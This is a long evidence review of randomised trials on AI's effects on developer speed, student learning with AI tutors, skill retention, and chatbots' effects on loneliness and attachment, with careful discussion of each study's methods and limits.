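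Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the time saving it measures. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9.5 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 87.5, a saving of about 20%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 5%.

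METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR (2026) concludes that developers are probably faster with AI in early 2026 than they were a year before, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. So the 19% slowdown can't be used to judge current tools, and no equally reliable estimate has replaced it.

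The developers' refusals are evidence that they value the tool, because they turned down actual paid work to keep using it, whereas the offers in the survey of AI users described earlier were imaginary. But the refusals don't necessarily mean that the tool makes them much faster. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People might choose the less tiring way even if it took just as long, and timing their work wouldn't measure the benefit of being less tired.

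METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by letting everybody use AI. In its pilot, METR randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. There was only one task, so nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI. But the experiment compares two AI models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with having no AI.

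### How far to trust a reported gain

The 2025 trial showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower, but not that they always overrate it. In the second trial, the ten developers who returned were about 18% faster with AI, close to the 20% speedup that developers in the first trial had believed they were getting. If the 18% estimate is right, much the same belief went from badly wrong in spring to roughly correct by winter, although the developers had no better way of checking it.

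Reported gains have meanwhile become very large. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, and median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was running its first trial, which found a slowdown. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the survey and the trial covered different people and value isn't the same as speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they had the trial result in mind. Someone who spends the saved time on low-priority jobs can triple their speed and add little value, so there is good reason to ask about both.

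### Three tutors, three results

For students, the task matters less than what they can do afterwards. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. In those studies, students did better at maths, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed once they worked alone. Three larger trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had conflicting results.

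Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the most encouraging trial, in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of 48 maths classes to use Google's Gemini in its Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. For eight weeks, teachers used it in half of their lessons. They introduced a topic, had pairs of students work through it with Gemini, and then led a discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes, enough to move a student from the middle of a group of 100 up about 10 places.

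Google developed the tool it was testing, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests. Google equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress. That figure is so high for an eight-week trial partly because students in low- and middle-income countries usually progress slowly, at roughly 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year on these figures. Students who started out stronger also gained more. On the trial's estimates, a student who started 1 SD above the average would gain about 0.45 SD, compared with only about 0.06 SD for a student who started 1 SD below it.

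*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades whose remedial maths sessions would use Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The tutor gave hints and withheld answers. Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to earlier findings for the same website without an AI tutor.

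The students had hardly used the tutor. Nearly all of them (96%) tried it at least once, so a survey question about whether they had "ever" used AI would have shown almost universal adoption. But in the second year, the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and asked for its help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded Khan Academy, stresses a larger estimate of 0.14 SD for students who take part for a full year. That figure comes from the study, but it too is for the whole programme and not for the AI tutor.

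The third trial found that an AI tutor lowered students' grades. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add the tutor to their courses in autumn 2025. The university wanted the trial before it offered the tutor to all 40,000 students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). Final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor when comparing sections of the same course, and 0.29 SD lower across all the courses, though the second estimate is less certain. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college.

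Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online activities, such as discussions, quizzes and assignments (−0.90 SD). They may have learned less because they asked the tutor questions instead of doing the work. Lower participation may also have reduced grades directly where instructors gave credit for those activities, in which case the drop in grades would overstate the drop in learning. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers could also have noticeably affected the results.

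### Supervision, design and incentives

A fourth trial makes it harder to attribute the Maryland result to AI tutors in general. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The researchers randomly assigned instructors to introduce the tools at once or wait a term. Some classes practised exam questions with a coach that asked for their reasoning, while others interviewed AI characters playing a company's customers or managers. Scores rose by 0.32 SD (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) on supervised exams where nobody could use AI.

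| Trial | When students used AI | What the AI mainly did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In lessons led by a teacher | Asked guiding questions | +0.26 SD in a maths test |
| Tennessee | When they chose to, during remedial sessions | Gave hints and withheld answers | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in a maths test |
| Maryland | When they chose to | Gave information, explanations and solutions | −0.37 SD in final grades |
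| 19 universities | As each instructor planned | Coached, set practice and played roles | +0.32 SD in supervised exams |

The clearest difference was in supervision. In Sierra Leone, a teacher decided when students would use Gemini and discussed the results with them, and 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had asked for. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper described by FutureEd, also suggests that supervision matters. It found signs that students were handing their work to AI, but only on problems that are easy to hand over, and the signs disappeared when students were supervised. The study was observational, so it is weaker evidence than a trial.

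Getting students to use a tutor more doesn't guarantee that they learn more. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) assigned young children to use an AI reading tutor alone or with a human tutor beside them. The human tutors increased use of the AI tutor, but Oreopoulos and Low note that the children's achievement did not rise with it. Anyone judging the programme by a company's usage logs alone would have thought it was working.

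The design of the tool can matter as much. Tech & Learning describes an earlier trial in Turkey in which nearly a thousand high school students practised maths with an ordinary version of GPT-4, with a version that gave hints but not answers, or with no AI. The ordinary version improved their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% in a later exam without it. The version with hints did not lower exam scores. Students who had used the ordinary version didn't think they had learned any less.

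But withholding answers can't be the whole explanation, since Khanmigo also withheld them and had little effect. Tighter control isn't always better, either. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first.

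Those students stood to earn money or some other reward for their exam performance, which may be why they used the tutor to learn. A student with a problem set due at midnight has more reason to use it to finish the work. At Maryland, about 74% of requests asked for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Students may also not know how to study with a chatbot. In a university experiment by Gallegos, showing students how to use a course assistant for learning raised their exam scores by 0.21 SD.

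Li and colleagues think their trial succeeded because instructors knew their own classes. That may be right, but the Maryland instructors also chose their tutor's materials and whether it would teach directly or coach. The trials differed in other ways too. Li and colleagues' instructors volunteered a plan for using AI and got regular technical support, and the researchers measured exam results instead of whole-course grades. The researchers also decided, after the trial had begun, to leave out classes whose exams allowed students to use AI. The rule is sensible, because AI help in an exam would hide what students had learned, but setting it late gave the researchers some room to affect the result.

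In their trial, course evaluations were no better in the classes that learned more (−0.11 SD, which could easily be chance), so a university that judged the tools by those evaluations would have seen no benefit. When a separate survey asked students directly about the AI, 16 times as many said it had improved the course as said it had made it worse. The exam results suggest that these students were right on average, but the Turkish students with the answer-giving chatbot did not notice that they had learned less.

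Students in the university control groups could presumably use ChatGPT, so those trials compare a course's own AI with whatever help students found for themselves. Few trials compare AI with a human tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) did so with students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. That is a strong point in AI's favour for students who can't afford a tutor.

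### Ten minutes with AI, then none

Many users say in surveys that AI has sharpened their thinking, but surveys don't test how well they think without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested people without AI in three experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

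The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, after using AI | 57% | 20% |
| First experiment, after working alone | 73% | 11% |
| Second experiment, after using AI | 71% | 10% |
| Second experiment, after working alone | 77% | 7% |

The second experiment is better evidence than the first, in which the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. That removed 41 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because people who couldn't do fractions could still get the answers from the chatbot. The remaining groups were no longer alike. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to leave out using a test everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points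 to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be chance. A third experiment, with 201 people, gave similar evidence for reading comprehension.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who had worked alone. But people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so these results don't show that asking for hints is harmless. Those who had the chatbot and ignored it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had it. Ignoring it can't have made them better at fractions, so much of that difference must come from who these people were.

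The experiments show that people can do worse straight after a short spell with AI, but not that AI damaged an ability they already had. The group without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, and most of the AI group had not, so part of the gap may be due to missed practice. Some people in the AI group may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the chatbot, especially as their pay didn't depend on their answers. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

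In a 2026 trial, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a code library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, taken without AI, that half scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The AI group had finished the tasks only slightly sooner, and the difference could be due to chance. Within that group, those who had asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than those who had just let it write the code.

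AI can also teach people while it helps them. When the customer-support assistant broke down for a time, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. They had seen many good replies to real customers and seem to have learned some of them. An agent has to read a suggested reply to decide whether to send it, whereas a student can copy the answer to a fraction problem without reading the working.

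### If the tool stays available

A natural reply is that this matters little if people will always have the tool. Few people mind that they can no longer do long division. On this view, trials that remove AI before the test measure how people perform in a situation that seldom comes up.

Some arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose a task takes 10 hours by hand and 6 with AI, but relying on AI makes the person rusty, so it then takes them 12 hours by hand. They still save time overall if they can use AI for more than a third of their tasks. A fairly serious loss of skill can therefore be worth it for someone who has AI available and rarely has to work without it.

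This assumes that the lost skill makes no difference while the person is using AI, but it often will, because somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong. If rusty users take longer to find its mistakes, so that a task with AI takes them 9 hours instead of 6, they save time overall only if they use it for more than two-thirds of their tasks. Chen and Stratton found that checking code had become the bottleneck in firms that use AI agents, so the ability to read and judge code may be worth more than before. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding errors.

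Better models may need less checking, which would strengthen the reply. But they can't do much to stop people losing access in other ways, such as when an employer bans a tool, a company raises its price, or an exam or job interview doesn't allow it.

The reply also works better for adults who already have a skill than for children still learning one. An accountant who gets slower at mental arithmetic still knows what a percentage is and can tell when a total looks wrong. A twelve-year-old who gets fraction answers from a chatbot may never learn what the answers mean, and children who struggle with fractions tend to struggle with later mathematics. A chatbot in the algebra lesson will help such a child finish the exercises, but the child may not know enough to ask it a useful question.

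## Randomised trials of mood, loneliness and social life

A trial of work or learning can end with a timed task or an exam. In trials of mood and loneliness, researchers mostly have to ask people how they feel, and people can miss a small change or imagine one. People enjoyed talking to a chatbot in most of these trials, but they were better off weeks later in only a few.

### Five versions of one chatbot

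Kirk and colleagues built five versions of the same chatbot to test how a friendly manner affects people over time. They started with Llama 3.1, a freely available model, and found a pattern in its internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or taking a personal interest in the user. Adding this pattern, known as a steering vector, made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder. They used this method instead of simply instructing the model to be friendly because users can persuade a model to ignore an instruction. In tests, requests for a different manner barely changed the steered models.

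In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose which version of the chatbot each person got, whether the topics were emotional or political, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

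After each conversation, people rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions led the cold ones by 11 points in the first session but by only 4 in the twentieth. The lead shrank because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. A company that tested these versions for a day would overestimate how much more engaging people would find the warm ones a month later. People never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

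The warm versions, however, increased attachment. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were over, and those with a warm version scored 6 points higher than those with a cold one. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warm ones. People who had used a warm version were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. When the trial ended, 44% of participants chose to stay and say goodbye to the chatbot for no extra pay.

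Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. It is natural to feel sad then, so the rise is weaker evidence of growing attachment than a steady rise over the month would have been.

People found the moderately warm version of Llama the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth. The typical 2025 model was about halfway between Llama's ordinary manner and the moderately warm version.

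### One more person in every 23

The researchers next estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. They measured liking with the ratings after each conversation and wanting with the weekly question about sadness.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

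The 23% in the last row wanted the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependency is forming. The sign is a loose one because the main classification uses only the direction of each change, so it includes people whose liking fell and whose sadness rose very slightly. It also doesn't require any loss of sleep, company or health.

To compare the versions, the researchers used a measure from medicine called the number needed to harm. This is how many people have to be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

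number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The published figures imply rates of about 25.2% with a warm version and 20.8% with a cold one, a difference of 4.4 percentage points, and 1/0.044 is about 23. In a group of 23 people, about five would show the pattern with a cold chatbot and about six with a warm one, so the figure doesn't mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent.

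The number needed to harm was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. People who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, which is closest to how people use a companion app, showed the pattern about 9 percentage points more often than people who had neither, so the number needed to harm was 11.

The figure of 23 for warmth is uncertain. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase and so is more likely to find one. On an ordinary two-sided test, the result would be borderline. The true number could be as low as about 12, or so high that warmth hardly matters. The evidence for the combined figure of 11 is stronger.

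### No gain in health, but compared with what?

Participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and well-being before and after the month. People enjoyed the warm versions more and became more attached to them, but their emotional health was the same as that of people who used the cold versions (a difference of 0.00 SD, with a margin of 0.05 either way). The difference in social health was 0.04 SD, which could easily be chance. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics.

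Everyone in the month-long trial used AI, so none of these comparisons shows whether a month of AI is better or worse than no AI. To address that question, Kirk and colleagues compared these participants with people in another trial who had only one session. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random. People who had discussed emotional topics for a month had about the same emotional health as the one-session group, while those who had discussed politics had slightly better emotional health. The paper's statement that four weeks of AI brought no discernible benefit therefore fits the emotional conversations better than the political ones. The finding that a month of use doubled the odds of saying goodbye also relies on this non-random comparison between trials.

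The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, described earlier, has a similar gap. Fang and colleagues varied the topic of conversation and whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, but they assigned nobody to go without a chatbot. They found no clear differences between types of conversation, but they would also have found none if every type had made people slightly lonelier to the same degree.

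### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can create a group without AI by taking it away from people who already use it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports a trial, run between May and July 2026, of 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 84% used it most often for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

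The table shows how the 14-day group's changes differed from those of the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | No |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | No |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Borderline |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | No |

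Mood and wider well-being did not change significantly.

About four in five of these people had used AI for social purposes, but relationships and personal reflection accounted for only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected. ChatGPT therefore probably wasn't replacing friends directly most of the time. But ordinary tasks often involve other people too. Without AI, some participants asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. About 8% of participants' written comments described turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Overall, 42% of comments described better social interactions, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones.

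Users would have trouble reporting this kind of loss in a survey. Someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT knows that it saved time, but is unlikely to notice that they would otherwise have phoned their mother.

An effect of 0.10 SD is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. It could still matter across a population. If we call the loneliest 20% of people "very lonely", a shift of 0.10 SD would reduce that share to about 17%, assuming that loneliness follows a bell curve and everyone shifts equally.

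The estimate is also imprecise, since the reported statistics are compatible with a reduction of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The range at the follow-up was about 0.03 to 0.30 SD. Because the two ranges overlap so much, the larger follow-up estimate of 0.16 SD doesn't show that the effect grew after people went back to AI.

### How far to trust the loneliness result

Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably left out the people who value AI most, as did the Facebook experiment described earlier. The results apply to regular users who were willing to go without it for two weeks, and others might have lost much more.

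Participants also knew what they had given up. Someone who agrees to two weeks without AI may expect to see more of their friends, and may then remember more of the times they met. The researchers gave the comparison group a day without AI partly to reduce this problem, but one day creates weaker expectations than fourteen. The lack of improvement in mood counts somewhat against this explanation, because people who were only giving the expected answers would probably have said they were happier too.

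Dropout may also have biased the result. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn $80 for staying off AI and the second only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, that group would look lonelier than it was. But to explain the whole effect, the extra dropouts would need to have improved by roughly 0.6 SD more than their group's average. That seems unlikely, although a smaller difference could have exaggerated the result.

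The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made the trial more sensitive than that, but it could still easily have missed a true effect of 0.10 SD. When a study can barely detect an effect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large.

People's reports of their later AI use are a further reason for caution. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (−0.43 SD). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in time was only −0.11 SD and could easily be due to chance. The records cover fewer people and leave out other AI tools, so both results could be right. But people who had just managed two weeks without AI may also have overestimated how much their habits had changed. If so, they may have overestimated the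 change in their social lives too, and there are no records of social contact to check those reports against.

### A daily conversation about oneself

A much larger French trial added AI instead of removing it. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those assigned to the conversations rated them as pleasant, more so than the comparison group did. Yet the people assigned to the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone.

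The experiment in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) would have looked like a success if the researchers had only asked whether people enjoyed the conversations. They had also planned to ask how much people would want to be paid to give up AI for a week, and they noted in their analysis plan that this price might rise even if well-being did not.

According to the plan, talking to an AI every day could help people understand their feelings and get on better with others, or it could do harm by making them dwell on their problems or by replacing human company. The results fit the second possibility. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

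The harm could be small. The trial's registration, Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), gives 0.06 SD as the smallest effect the planned sample could reliably detect. A statistically clear result could therefore still be smaller than the change in loneliness when people gave up AI.

It is also hard to know how much of the harm came from AI. The instructions told people to talk about personal matters such as their feelings and concerns every day, which might make anyone dwell on them. A third group that wrote about the same things in a diary would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on personal matters. Many participants presumably would not have chosen to have these conversations. A person who turns to a chatbot after a bad day may get more out of it than someone who has to think of a worry because the study requires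 one.

### Minutes after a chat, and weeks after

The best-known evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from much shorter experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds of chatbot. One 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one that was deliberately useless had none. The positive result held up when people had daily conversations for a week.

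This is compatible with the French result, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an hour without making someone less lonely over the month. Kirk and colleagues saw something similar. People who had talked to a warm version were in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month and didn't lead to better health.

In an experiment at the University of British Columbia (UBC), 296 students in their first semester spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that negative moods eased right after a conversation with either a person or the chatbot. After two weeks, however, only the students who had texted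 a person were less lonely, and the chatbot had reduced loneliness no more than the journal had.

The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain its failure. UBC News (2026) reports that students were more likely to respond with empathy when talking to a person. The researchers suggest that people may need to give support as well as receive it. A more practical explanation is that two new students who text every day can also meet for lunch.

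When the study ended, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had used the chatbot and then those who had kept a journal. Texting a person had also helped most. But the chatbot had done no more for loneliness than the journal, so judging the activities by continued use would correctly put texting a person first but overrate the chatbot.

### When a trial finds no effect

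*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health.

A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. With about 78 people finishing in each group, it could reliably detect a difference of around 0.45 SD. To detect 0.10 SD, it would have needed nearly 1,600 people in each group. The result makes a large change in either direction unlikely, but it is compatible with a slight benefit or with the slight harm that the French trial may have found.

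The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but not after three. Replika may have made people want company without satisfying that desire, or it may have encouraged them to seek out friends. If the second explanation is right, we might expect their social lives to improve, but the trial was too small to show whether they did.

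People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better on a separate questionnaire about their social health. They could still be right if the questionnaire missed what had improved. But researchers relying only on a survey question about whether Replika had helped would have counted them as having benefited.

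### An app that sends people to other people

The clearest lasting benefits came from an app built to improve well-being. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either get access to the app, Flourish, or join a waiting list. Its chatbot asks how users feel and suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment, going for a walk or having a meaningful conversation. After six weeks, students with the app scored 0.33 SD higher on positive feelings than those without it. They also gained in belonging and resilience, and their loneliness fell faster.

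The app had no clear effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings, and most of the gains were only just statistically significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. Students on the waiting list knew they weren't getting the app, so expectations could explain some of the benefit. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to compare the app with another activity to rule this out.

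Loneliness fell among the students on the waiting list too, probably because they made friends as the term went on. Without a comparison group, the whole fall among app users would have looked like an effect of the app. The same caution applies to a New York pilot that Osmonbekov mentions, in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely.

| What people did | Compared with | Length | Effect on loneliness |
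|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a warm chatbot | Talking to a cold one | 4 weeks | No clear effect |
| Gave up AI assistants | Giving them up for one day | 2 weeks | Fell |
| Had daily personal conversations with AI | Carrying on as usual | 4 weeks | Rose |
| Chatted with an AI "friend" | Writing in a journal | 2 weeks | No clear effect |
| Chatted with Replika | Playing word games | 3 weeks | No clear effect |
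| Used Flourish | Being on a waiting list | 6 weeks | Fell |

Trial length alone can't explain these differences, since the longest trial had one of the best results for AI. What using the tool involves seems to matter more. Students spent only about 5 to 20 minutes a week on Flourish, and many of its suggestions involved other people. The French participants had to make time for a personal conversation with AI every day, and their instructions didn't tell them to spend time with friends afterwards. Similarly, giving up ChatGPT seems to have helped because people had to ask each other for things again.

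A trial's result also depends on its comparison group. In the Canadian experiment, the chatbot did as well as a journal but worse than a fellow student. Flourish has been tested only against a waiting list, so nobody knows how it would compare with a daily text from a classmate.

The participants also differed in what they had to gain or lose. New students are surrounded by potential friends, so a nudge towards other people can help them a lot, and an evening with a chatbot may mean missing a real chance to meet someone. A housebound widower may have no such chance to miss. None of the trials in the table specifically recruited people who had turned to a companion app because they had nobody else to talk to. Without the chatbot, these people might spend another evening in silence rather than see a friend or play a word game. An average across students or the general public is a poor guide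 to whether the chatbot is better for them than that silence.
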